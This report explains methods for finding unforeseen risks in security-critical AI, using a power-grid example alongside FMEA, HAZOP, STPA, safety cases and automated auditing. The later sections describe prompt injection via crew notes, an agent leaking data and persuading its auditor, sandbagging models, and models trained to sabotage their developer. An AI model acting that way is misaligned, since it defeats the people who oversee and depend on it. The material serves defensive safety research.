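# Assessing unforeseen risks of AI systems in security-critical settings

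## What counts as an unforeseen risk in a security-critical AI system

A risk of an AI system is unforeseen if it was not on the assessors' dated list of risks when an organisation approved the system for use. This includes risks the assessors overlooked as well as risks that were new. Whether a more diligent assessor would have found the risk is a separate question, mostly for lawyers, who ask what a provider could reasonably have foreseen.

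Such risks matter most in security-critical settings, meaning those where failure or attack could endanger national security, essential services or many lives. Examples include military command, intelligence analysis, water supply and electricity. US policy covers similar areas. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June 2026 executive order directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, military information systems and civilian federal systems, and aims to protect critical infrastructure.

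A system is security-critical because of the damage it could cause, whatever kind of data it handles. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows a lower initial priority for systems that deal only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data, such as readings from the physical environment. Much of the AI in a power plant would fit that description. NIST adds that such systems can still have downstream safety implications, and in a security-critical setting that caveat matters more than the lower initial priority.

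### A grid operator as an example

A hypothetical company runs the electricity grid for 1.2 million customers. Its control room bought an AI system from a software vendor, which trained it on ten years of the company's archives and on simulated emergencies. The system receives voltages, currents and switch positions from the substations, along with weather forecasts, the maintenance schedule and short notes from field crews. It ranks alarms so that the important ones appear at the top of the screen when a storm sets off thousands. It also recommends switching actions, which open or close breakers to route power around a fault. It cannot operate a breaker itself, and a human dispatcher has to confirm each action.

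Dispatchers rely on the system most directly. Repair crews rely on it without seeing it, because they touch lines that the control room has told them are dead. Hospitals, waterworks and neighbouring grids also depend on it indirectly. Possible attackers include a foreign military preparing a blackout, an extortion gang and an employee with a grudge. Any of them could attack without access to the breakers. False sensor readings, a tampered vendor update or misleading text in a crew's note might be enough to produce a bad recommendation that a tired dispatcher confirms.

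### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a live power line that a repair crew believes is dead, or a recommendation to close a breaker onto a damaged cable. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. NIST defines risk in nearly the same way, but its definition, adapted from the international risk management standard ISO 31000, also includes good consequences.

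The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. As an illustration, suppose that once in ten years the system would recommend an action that blacks out 40,000 customers for two hours. The expected loss is 0.1 × 40,000 × 2 = 8,000 customer-hours a year. A minor fault that cuts off 400 customers for two hours, ten times a year, has the same expected loss. A grid operator would not treat the two alike, because the large blackout may also cut power to a hospital and the pumping stations. Multiplying hides this difference, which is a good reason to record likelihood and severity separately.

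Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. If dispatchers catch nine bad recommendations out of ten, 800 of the 8,000 customer-hours remain (again illustrative). NIST wants providers to document residual risk so that users know what risk they are accepting. It also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because it wastes effort that would do more good elsewhere. The company can document the 800 customer-hours, but the actual residual risk also includes every harm that the assessors never listed.

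### Three kinds of surprise

Some risks are unforeseen only because the assessor did not ask the people who already knew about them. Another customer of the same vendor may have noticed, and recorded in its incident file, that the ranking pushes down alarms from old transformers because the dispatchers in the archive tended to ignore them. These overlooked risks are in principle the easiest to prevent, but the people who need the knowledge often lack it. NIST points out that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that customers may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the developer never saw.

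Known hazards can also combine in unexpected ways. Suppose the grid company's list includes frozen telemetry, where a substation keeps sending its last good reading after the data link fails, and lines that are out of service for repair. Each hazard has its own safeguard. Together they are much more dangerous, because the frozen reading shows a healthy, lightly loaded line where a crew is working, and the system recommends moving power onto it. A list of 60 hazards, for example, contains 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. Most of these combinations are harmless, but someone has to determine which ones are.

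Unforeseen risks also include failures that nobody had previously described. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A hazard list drawn up beforehand would probably not have included snow. A comparable failure on the grid might be a system that ranks alarms lower at night because the night shifts in its archive logged fewer of them.

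It seems better to call a failure undescribed when nobody had described it specifically enough to act on, even if the general category was familiar. The snow is an example of spurious correlation, which textbooks have covered for decades. But the grid company needs to know specifically about the night shift, because it cannot build a safeguard against spurious correlation in general. The boundary is unclear, and two competent assessors could classify the same incident differently.

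### Why AI systems surprise their assessors

Conventional control software does what its programmers wrote, and an inspector can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training data, which in effect serve as its specification. The National Academies conclude that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. As an illustration, a power grid with 200 switches, each open or closed, has 2²⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, while ten years of one-minute snapshots provide only about 5.3 million records. In states missing from the data, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that a situation between two training examples should get a response between the two known responses. Some learning algorithms have trouble with this, and the assumption is especially risky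 on a grid, where the position of a single switch can decide whether a line carries no power or is overloaded.

Engineers also cannot easily write down the missing requirements afterwards. The National Academies ask how one would formally specify that an image contains a car. Without such a specification, engineers mostly cannot prove mathematically that the system behaves correctly, so they rely on testing, which can cover only some of the possible situations.

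Training also favours common cases, because a learning algorithm keeps its total error low by trading more mistakes on rare cases for fewer on common ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the grid system errs in 1% of routine situations and 30% of unusual ones, and that unusual situations make up 1% of a normal year. Its overall error rate is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0129, or about 1.3%. If the unusual share rises to 40% in a week of ice storms, the error rate becomes 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.126, almost ten times as high, even though the model has not changed.

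Engineers call this distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data a system receives after deployment. The National Academies cite medical imaging systems that are trained on patients at a university hospital and then used on military veterans or rural patients. A shift can also arise when the training data include few examples of some intended conditions or come from a simulator. The grid vendor has little choice but to use a simulator because archives contain so few real near-blackouts.

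An obvious defence is to confine the system to its domain of use, the described range of inputs and conditions for which it is meant to work, and to have it refuse to operate elsewhere. That requires a detector for conditions outside the domain. For a driver-assistance system built for freeways, daylight and good weather, the detector might combine satellite positioning with a camera that checks for fog. If the camera's software is learned, the detector will make mistakes too. For a power grid, even describing the domain is hard. If the domain is "normal operation and single faults", someone still has to decide whether two faults eleven minutes apart are one event or two.

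The problem remains even when a system stays inside the domain, because many domains are what the National Academies call open worlds, in which new things keep appearing. A system there has to detect novelty, and learned systems detect it only in respects that varied during training. If the clocks in every substation agreed throughout the ten years of archives, nothing in its training would have led the grid system to represent disagreement between clocks. Data from a substation whose clock has drifted may then look familiar to the system. More varied training data help, but no one can guarantee that they include every relevant kind of variation.

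Test results from before deployment apply only partly to a system in operation. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation, and that some risks are latent at first and grow as a system adapts. Third-party components also make risk harder to measure, and a developer may use risk metrics that do not match its customer's, or may not disclose them. Experts do not agree on reliable metrics, and people can game the existing ones. Opaque or badly documented systems are even harder to measure. Human performance, the natural baseline, is also difficult to use because an AI system does the task differently. A dispatcher scans a screen of alarms and phones a colleague, while the grid system scores every alarm at once. NIST concludes that being unable to measure a risk properly does not by itself show that the risk is high or low.

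Adversaries add to the risk, and more data from ordinary operation does not solve the problem. Accident statistics assume that failures happen by chance, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. If the grid system fails on one input in a million (illustrative), chance will seldom produce that input, but an attacker may find it by searching and can then use it at will. The failure rate over ordinary inputs is therefore a very poor guide to the failure rate under attack, and once defenders close one route the attacker tries another. The National Academies report that stickers and similar changes to real objects have fooled computer vision systems, and that by 2025 researchers had achieved not much above 70% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, an established test of resistance to such manipulation. Methods that prove robustness mathematically covered only narrow classes of attack and did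 not scale to large networks.

The methods of attack keep changing too. In November 2026, NIST (2026) issued a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which carry out tasks by themselves. It classifies attacks by criteria that include the life-cycle stage they target and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the same month, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) counted attacks on these systems as incidents, alongside harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions ("SI" is the US government's new label for AI). This broad definition makes sense for the grid company because, when a wrong recommendation first appears, nobody in the control room can tell whether a frozen sensor or an intruder caused it.

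### Three assessments, and the standards behind them

A risk assessment identifies what can go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe it would be, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. In safety engineering, it starts with hazard analysis, and any gaps there carry over into everything that follows, from safeguards to test plans. Judging whether a risk is acceptable depends on values as much as calculation. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, and concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where that question remains unresolved.

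A sensitivity assessment measures how much an output, or a risk estimate, changes when inputs or assumptions change. The grid company could shift one voltage reading by 2% and see whether the top alarm changes. It could also vary an assumption behind its risk estimate. The residual risk of 800 customer-hours a year assumed that dispatchers catch 90% of bad recommendations. If they catch only 70%, the estimate triples to 2,400 (illustrative). It therefore depends heavily on an assumption about tired dispatchers that may have had little evidence behind it.

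Transparency assessment covers what the vendor discloses about the system, to whom, and whether anyone can check it. A regulator may receive test reports that the dispatchers never see. The vendor may state an accuracy figure without releasing the test data, so the company cannot verify the figure.

Organisations usually take these procedures from technical standards, which set out agreed requirements, methods or terms for a kind of product or activity. Expert committees under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write most international standards. Private bodies write others, such as UL Solutions' UL 4600 on the safety of autonomous products. The National Academies distinguish "horizontal" standards, which apply to a technology wherever it appears, such as IEC 61508 for programmable safety electronics, from "vertical"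 ones for a single domain. Standards are normally voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. NIST's framework is also voluntary. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

### "AI" and "SI" in US documents

The new title comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The June order had still said "artificial intelligence". A law firm's summary, Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in future correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are. SI still covers whatever federal law already defines as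 AI, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. The grid system, which only ranks and recommends, therefore qualifies. The definition may change, since the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

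In the technology industry, "superintelligence", usually one word, means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but "SI system" in a NIST draft just means an AI system. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the State and Energy Departments using both "SI" and "AI" on the same pages, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Wiley sees a practical problem if federal wording diverges from that of international standards, state laws and company compliance programmes. The contract the grid company signed last year uses "AI", and the federal guidance it now consults uses "SI", so its compliance staff will have to record that both terms cover the same alarm-ranking software.

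## Finding hazards by structured analysis

Experts asked what could go wrong will mostly think of accidents they have seen or read about. Safety engineers therefore use procedures that break the question into many small ones, which the team answers in turn. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system's parts, a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines what flows between them, and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the decisions that control them. The grid company could use all three, and the resulting lists of hazards would differ.

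### FMEA: starting from a part that fails

An FMEA team lists every component and the ways each can fail. It then traces each failure to its effect on the whole system and notes the likely causes and existing safeguards. Many teams also score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to rank the entries. One entry for the grid company would cover the data link at a substation, whose failure leaves the AI system working from a frozen reading. Illustrative scores of 8, 3 and 7 would give this entry 168 points.

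With a complete parts list, FMEA is good at catching single-part failures that people would otherwise overlook. It is poor at catching combinations, such as the frozen reading and the crew on the line, because it lists them in separate entries and has no step for considering them together.

The entry for the AI model is harder to fill in. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) points out that FMEA comes from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and engineers have measured how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design. The grid team can write "ranks an urgent alarm too low" as a failure mode but has no failure rate to put next to it, and the entry doesn't show which alarms are affected or when. Khlaaf would keep FMEA for individual hardware components,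 within a broader analysis of the whole system.

### HAZOP: starting from a flow that deviates

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP for process plants. A team divides the plant into sections, states what each section is supposed to do, and then applies a fixed set of guide words to properties such as flow and pressure. The usual words are *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse*, *as well as*, *part of*, *other than*, *early* and *late*. Each combination that makes sense, such as "no flow", is a deviation, and the team looks for its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against it.

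In a control room, most of the flows carry information. Consider the notes that field crews send to the AI system:

- *No*: the note never arrives.
- *Late*: it arrives after the system has made its recommendation.
- *Other than*: it names the wrong line.
- *As well as*: it contains extra text, perhaps an instruction planted by an attacker.

Applying *early* and *late* to the time stamps on substation readings would also lead the team to consider clock drift, which the training archive could not have revealed. The team can therefore use HAZOP to find some failures that nobody has described before, but only if they appear as a deviation in a flow the team has listed. For example, six flows with four properties each and nine guide words make 216 questions, which is tedious but feasible.

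HAZOP depends on a clear statement of what each section of the system is for. If a pipe has to carry 40 litres a second, a flow of 20 is clearly a deviation. The alarm ranking has to put the important alarms at the top, so the team must decide which alarms are important before it can recognise a deviation. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose not to use HAZOP in their study of AI agents, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, partly because it needs such a statement and partly because it does not assume an adversary. HAZOP teams also usually consider one deviation at a time, so they can miss combinations, as FMEA teams can.

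### STPA: starting from a loss

Many accidents happen even though every part works as its designers intended. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 in this class, along with cases where one faulty part set off a much wider failure. Engineers often cause such failures, the paper adds, by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly and leaving out the people and organisations around the machine. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed STPA, a four-stage procedure, for accidents of this kind.

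The team first names the losses it wants to prevent. For the grid company, one loss is the death or injury of a repair worker. It then identifies the hazards that could lead to each loss. In STPA, "hazard" has a narrower meaning than usual and refers to a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in worst-case conditions. Here the hazard is that a line carries power while a crew works on it.

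The second stage is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. Dispatchers operate the breakers and see the breakers' positions on a screen. The AI system receives sensor readings, the maintenance schedule and crew notes, and sends recommendations to the dispatchers. These recommendations count as control actions because they influence what the dispatchers do. A crew leader directs the repair work and reports to the control room by radio. The vendor updates the AI system, and management decides how many dispatchers work at night.

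In the third stage, the team considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table lists these for one action, a recommendation to restore power to line 14 by closing breaker 14.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example on the grid |
|---|---|
| Nobody provides it | The system makes no recommendation while a hospital on line 14 runs down its batteries |
| Someone provides it in the wrong circumstances | The system recommends closing the breaker while a crew is working on the line |
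| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The recommendation appears before the breaker at the far end is in position |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | An old recommendation stays on the screen after a crew has started work |

The unsafe control action in the second row is that *the AI system recommends closing breaker 14 while a crew is working on line 14*. In the fourth stage, the team asks how this could happen, including when nothing is broken. Suppose the maintenance schedule shows the repair ending at 16:00, but the crew needs another hour. The crew leader radios this to a dispatcher, who goes off shift without entering it in the schedule. At 16:10 the AI system correctly reads the schedule, which shows no work on the line, and recommends closing the breaker. The new dispatcher checks the same schedule and confirms the recommendation.

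The team can write a requirement from this scenario: *the system must not recommend restoring power to a line after a repair until the crew leader has recorded that everyone is clear*. A tester can check it by simulating a repair that runs past its scheduled end. FMEA would probably have missed the scenario, since no component failed. A HAZOP team might have found it by applying the guide word *late* to the schedule, but only if it had treated the schedule as a flow.

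STPA is therefore best at finding dangerous combinations, especially those that involve people and organisations, and weaker at finding the peculiarities of a learned model. No control diagram would reveal the night-shift bias in the alarm ranking, for example. But the requirement for line 14 applies whatever caused the bad recommendation, so the team can guard against some failures whose causes it does not know. Carlucci and colleagues also expect different analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They think the method addresses this by producing a written record that others can check.

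### A trial of STPA on frontier AI

Researchers proposed STPA for AI systems in 2022 and 2023. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) works through an example for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The example is a hypothetical AI company in which a language-model agent runs research experiments on confidential code. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, so other models monitor it, a human auditor checks suspicious work and a safeguards team can shut it down. The scenario comes from a safety-case sketch that Korbak and colleagues published earlier in 2025.

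Mylius listed six losses and referred to 18 hazards, then focused on one, the agent sending confidential data outside the company. He then described one scenario for each of four unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the safeguards team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown, because the company wants the research finished and security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, a command to reset the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nothing checks whether the reset worked. In a third, the agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

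Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The published frameworks of AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. However, Mylius compared STPA only with the safety-case sketch, which was never meant to be exhaustive, and not with a workshop. The trial therefore shows that STPA can lead an analyst to organisational causes, such as the missing authority, but not that a good workshop would have overlooked them.

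The trial also covered only the deployment phase and used no information from a real developer. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same things, and proposes that a company run a pilot, compare the results with its existing hazard list and record the cost. Google did something similar for the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Google estimates that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

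Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent at a generic AI developer. For one of the three, they read published safety frameworks as if they were a design document and looked for missing pieces of control. They found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points. The frameworks named no person or team responsible for four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model. They also named someone who could expand a deployment, but nobody who could scale it back. Companies may well have assigned these responsibilities without publishing them, so the finding is about the documents. The grid company could check its own contract in the same way, and might find that the vendor may install updates but nobody has the authority to remove one.

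### Crossing hazards with the domain of use

Khlaaf's method starts with the domain in which a system will be used, which engineers of self-driving cars call the operational design domain. Khlaaf argues that it is infeasible to assess a general-purpose model for every possible use, and that each intended application needs its own assessment. Aviation regulators similarly certify particular aircraft designs rather than flying vehicles in general.

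The assessors describe the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. They then consider what hazards could arise when entries from different headings combine. They record each hazard in a table, with its trigger, the relevant entries under each heading, its possible effects, and a rating that combines four levels of severity with five of frequency. After adding safeguards, they rate the hazard again.

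One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups. The trigger is use on non-white skin, the vector is training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The effect is a higher risk of missed cancers, which Khlaaf rates as critical in severity and probable in frequency.

Using the grid, the assessors would at some point consider the training data together with the people who labelled it. They would have to ask who logged the alarms in the archive and under what conditions, which might lead them to the night shift. FMEA and STPA tend to leave this kind of undescribed failure inside the model. Khlaaf also encourages organisations to add their own headings. A "time of day" heading would lead to the night shift sooner, but a team would probably add it only if it already suspected that the time mattered.

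The number of combinations limits the method in practice. If each of the five headings had six entries, for example, there would be 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, or 1,296 for a single application. Khlaaf leaves open how to determine the likelihood of a hazard, and gives worked examples but does not report a trial of whether assessors find more hazards with this method.

### Language models as hazard analysts

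Much of this work is repetitive, so engineers have begun to give it to language models. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the models do it, using 3,000 cases from industrial car projects. In each case, certified safety engineers had analysed the same malfunction, unintended drive force, in a particular traffic situation. Under the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. A lookup table turns the three ratings into a risk class. The lowest class needs only ordinary quality management, and classes A to D need increasingly strict safety measures.

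Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described the hazard and then assessed the risk in each of 1,000 test cases. Each model saw three solved examples per case. In a second version of the test, the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. Another language model scored the descriptions by comparing them with the engineers', and its scores agreed closely with experts' scores on a sample of 180 outputs.

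The models were very good at naming the people at risk, scoring up to 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their best score on the chain of events that leads to the accident was only 0.200. Their best score on the risk class was 0.261 on macro-F1, which also runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A few simple rules, with no AI, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

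Written reasoning made a dangerous error more common. The models put cases that needed special safety measures into the lowest class 14.9% of the time without it and 41.0% with it. They often misjudged whether a driver could still avoid the accident, and one such mistake can change the class because the class comes from the lookup table.

These results probably understate what current models can do, because stronger ones have come out since the test. The test also covered only one malfunction, and the low score for the chain of events may partly reflect problems with the reference answers. In one published example, the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road that does not appear in the printed scenario. Still, a safety team could reasonably use such models to suggest hazards, but should not let them set the risk class.

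Good software can at least keep a model from skipping questions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates a blank field for each of the four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The model has to fill in the field or explain why it does not apply. Models from five vendors analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, and listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, depending on the model. The paper measures coverage largely by keyword search, so the results show how much the models wrote and which themes they touched, but not how much was correct.

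Even a useful AI draft may make human analysts worse at finding hazards. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that people who start from an AI's list adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries and doubt their own findings when the AI did not mention them. Managers may also cut the time for analysis because the draft took only minutes. In Siddique's model these four effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst working alone finds 60% of the hazards, an AI system finds 40%, and their misses are independent. Working separately, they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76% between them. If the analyst starts from the AI's list and the effects multiply the analyst's 60% by 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the analyst finds only 31%. Together they then find 1 − 0.69 × 0.6 = 59%, slightly less than the analyst would have found alone.

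Siddique derived this from theory and from research on automation in other fields, and did not measure it in safety teams. Still, the grid company's engineers can easily guard against it by writing their own list before asking a model what is missing.

### Safety cases and defeaters

Once a team has identified hazards and chosen safeguards, it needs to show that the safeguards are sufficient. In many industries it does so with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence such as test results. A safety case can be biased, because people who want a system approved may look mainly for evidence in its favour.

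*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends defeaters as a countermeasure. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of the argument in an assurance case. Anyone who builds or reviews the case can attach one to a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning between them. Before the case is finished, the team has to refute each defeater with an argument or accept it as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the team dealt with it.

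Suppose the grid vendor claims that its system never recommends restoring power to a line where a crew is working, and offers as evidence 10,000 simulated storms with no such recommendation. A reviewer adds the defeater that every repair in the simulator ends on schedule. The test result is correct, but it doesn't cover repairs that run over. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between what a test measured and the more useful claim that people draw from it, and this defeater exposes a gap between the two. The vendor can add overruns to the simulator and test again, or a named manager at the grid company can accept the risk in writing.

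A team can record a defeater only if someone thinks of the doubt, so a team with little imagination will produce a safety case that looks tidy because it has few of them. One defeater, that the hazard list is incomplete, applies to every safety case. No team can fully refute it for a system in an open world, so an honest team has to record it as a residual risk.

### The dispute over frontier AI safety cases

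Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published several sketches of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that most of this work departs from the safety engineering it cites as its model. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The frontier AI versions mostly argue, at the time of release, that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. The paper points out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the argument for their safety. It also identifies a published safety case that gives evidence for a claim but leaves out the reasoning that should connect the two.

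The critics concede that some of the papers briefly discuss earlier stages. Their alternative is a worked argument about two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. They assembled it from published research and did not apply it to a real product.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains the best reply to this criticism, although it was written before the criticism appeared. It argues that classical safety cases assume a precise specification, known ways of failing and a design that stays fixed after approval. Developers of frontier models discover what a model can do only after training it, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. A safety case for such a system therefore has to rely heavily on testing and needs continual revision.

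This explains why a developer cannot complete the argument before training, but not why the argument should leave out the choice of training data or the decision to train at all. The critics seem to be right about this, and Lee and colleagues themselves want safety cases to cover the whole life cycle. At the grid company, the night-shift problem entered the system when the vendor chose the archive, and a safety case that began with the acceptance tests would have no natural place to address it.

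### Do these methods need predictable systems?

FMEA, HAZOP and safety cases were developed for machines whose designers knew how each part would behave. It is reasonable to doubt that they suit systems nobody fully understands wherever they need failure rates or a precise specification. Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical risk models for loss of control over AI because there is no agreed way to break such an event into steps and no catastrophic case from which to estimate its frequency. Bloomfield and Rushby add that whoever builds an application on a general-purpose model has to do most of the hazard analysis.

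Listing unsafe actions requires much less knowledge, because an STPA team has to know what the AI system can do to the things around it but not how it arrives at its decisions. In an example grid with 200 switches, the system can recommend opening or closing each one, which makes 400 basic recommendations. A new version of the model may choose among them differently, but the list stays the same. The objection is much stronger for an agent that can write and run its own programs, because nobody can list all of its possible actions.

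There is some evidence that STPA works on learned systems. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to software that monitors drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Two cases are limited evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby still call for new hazard analysis methods designed for AI.

Aviation accidents also suggest that predictable parts were never enough to make a system safe. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the software against its requirements. The faults were in the requirements, which did not cover every hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software responded to a single faulty sensor, whose failure the safety analysis had not properly addressed.

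When engineers cannot predict how a component will behave, Bloomfield and Rushby advise them to guard it with a simpler one. The grid company could install a conventional interlock that keeps a breaker open until the crew leader has signed off the repair, even if the AI system recommends closing it and the dispatcher confirms. Engineers can test such a device thoroughly because it does so little. But they will build it only if someone has already identified the hazard of restoring power to a line while a crew is working on it.

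## Finding failures by open-ended testing

Testers work with the system itself rather than the description that hazard analysts use, so they can find failures that no analyst listed, such as the night-shift bias in the grid company's alarm ranking. Whether they do depends largely on how much freedom they have during the test.

### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them. The grid vendor might collect 500 recorded storms, mark the alarm that should have ranked first in each, and count how often the system ranks that alarm first. Anyone can repeat the test after an update and compare the scores. But the cases cover only failures that someone thought of when choosing them. If the vendor took the correct answers from the archive, those answers reflect the night shift's habits, and a biased system may score better than an unbiased one.

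Testers confirm a failure by comparing the system's answer with the answer key, which works only if the key is right. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an audit of ScienceAgentBench, a 102-task benchmark, in which the benchmark's authors confirmed 12 defects. Some made a task impossible, and others caused the scoring to reject correct solutions.

### Red teams and bounties

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail. The grid company could give a retired dispatcher, a security specialist and a machine-learning engineer an isolated copy of the system for two weeks. They can follow up an odd answer, which a benchmark doesn't allow. A second tester then tries to reproduce each failure from the written record, several times if the system's answers vary. Someone from the control room judges whether the bad recommendation would matter.

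The results depend heavily on who is on the team, and it is hard to measure how much a team misses. Researchers have tried to find out with auditing games, in which one group plants a hidden fault in a model and another looks for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found the planted objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covers a harder problem, models that deliberately underperform on tests. Its one team of auditors examined ten models and could play only once, because people who know the answers cannot play again. The organisers therefore could not estimate a detection rate, though they judged humans better at detection than automated auditors.

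In a bounty programme, the organisation gives outsiders access to the system, publishes rules on which flaws count, and pays for each reported flaw that its staff can reproduce. This brings in many more testers, but they will look mainly for flaws that earn a payment, and the list of those flaws again depends on what the organisation thought of. Staff also have to weed out duplicates and mistaken reports. The grid company could hardly invite strangers into its live control system. It could offer them a copy with an invented grid, but they would then miss any failure that depends on the real grid.

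### Automated auditing

AI models can also test other models. In Petri, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, a person writes a "seed instruction" that describes a situation. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the surroundings over many turns, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seed instructions with two auditor models, producing 362 conversations for each tested model. Three judges scored every conversation. People still choose the situations, although the auditor can improvise within them.

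Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations. A human researcher who did not know which models were which then examined the results for two hours and classified all five models correctly.

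The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent, but this got lost among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. For example, if 1,999 conversations score 1 and one scores 10, the average is only 1.0045. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores, and anyone who relies on automated audits should probably do the same. The result is encouraging, but it comes from five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

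*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured false alarms on a larger scale. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own smaller dataset, and a malicious customer can use this to remove safeguards. The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run a benchmark, and adapt its tests to any suspected problem. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful and five harmless models.

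With all its tools, the auditor caught the harmful models in 56.2% of audits at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the benchmark alone caught 19.4% at the same rate. This is good evidence for open-ended testing, but the 56.2% figure is fragile. There were only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single false alarm, and when the researchers allowed none, detection fell to 6.2%. Combining audits helped even with just two of the tools, as a second agent that reviewed ten audits at a time caught 49.4% without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor.

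Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be a burden when harmful models are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 customer models were harmful, at the rates above the auditor would flag about 6 of them and about 10 harmless ones, so most alarms would be false. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of auditors for AI-written code and data, therefore warns against trusting a detection rate quoted without its false-alarm rate.

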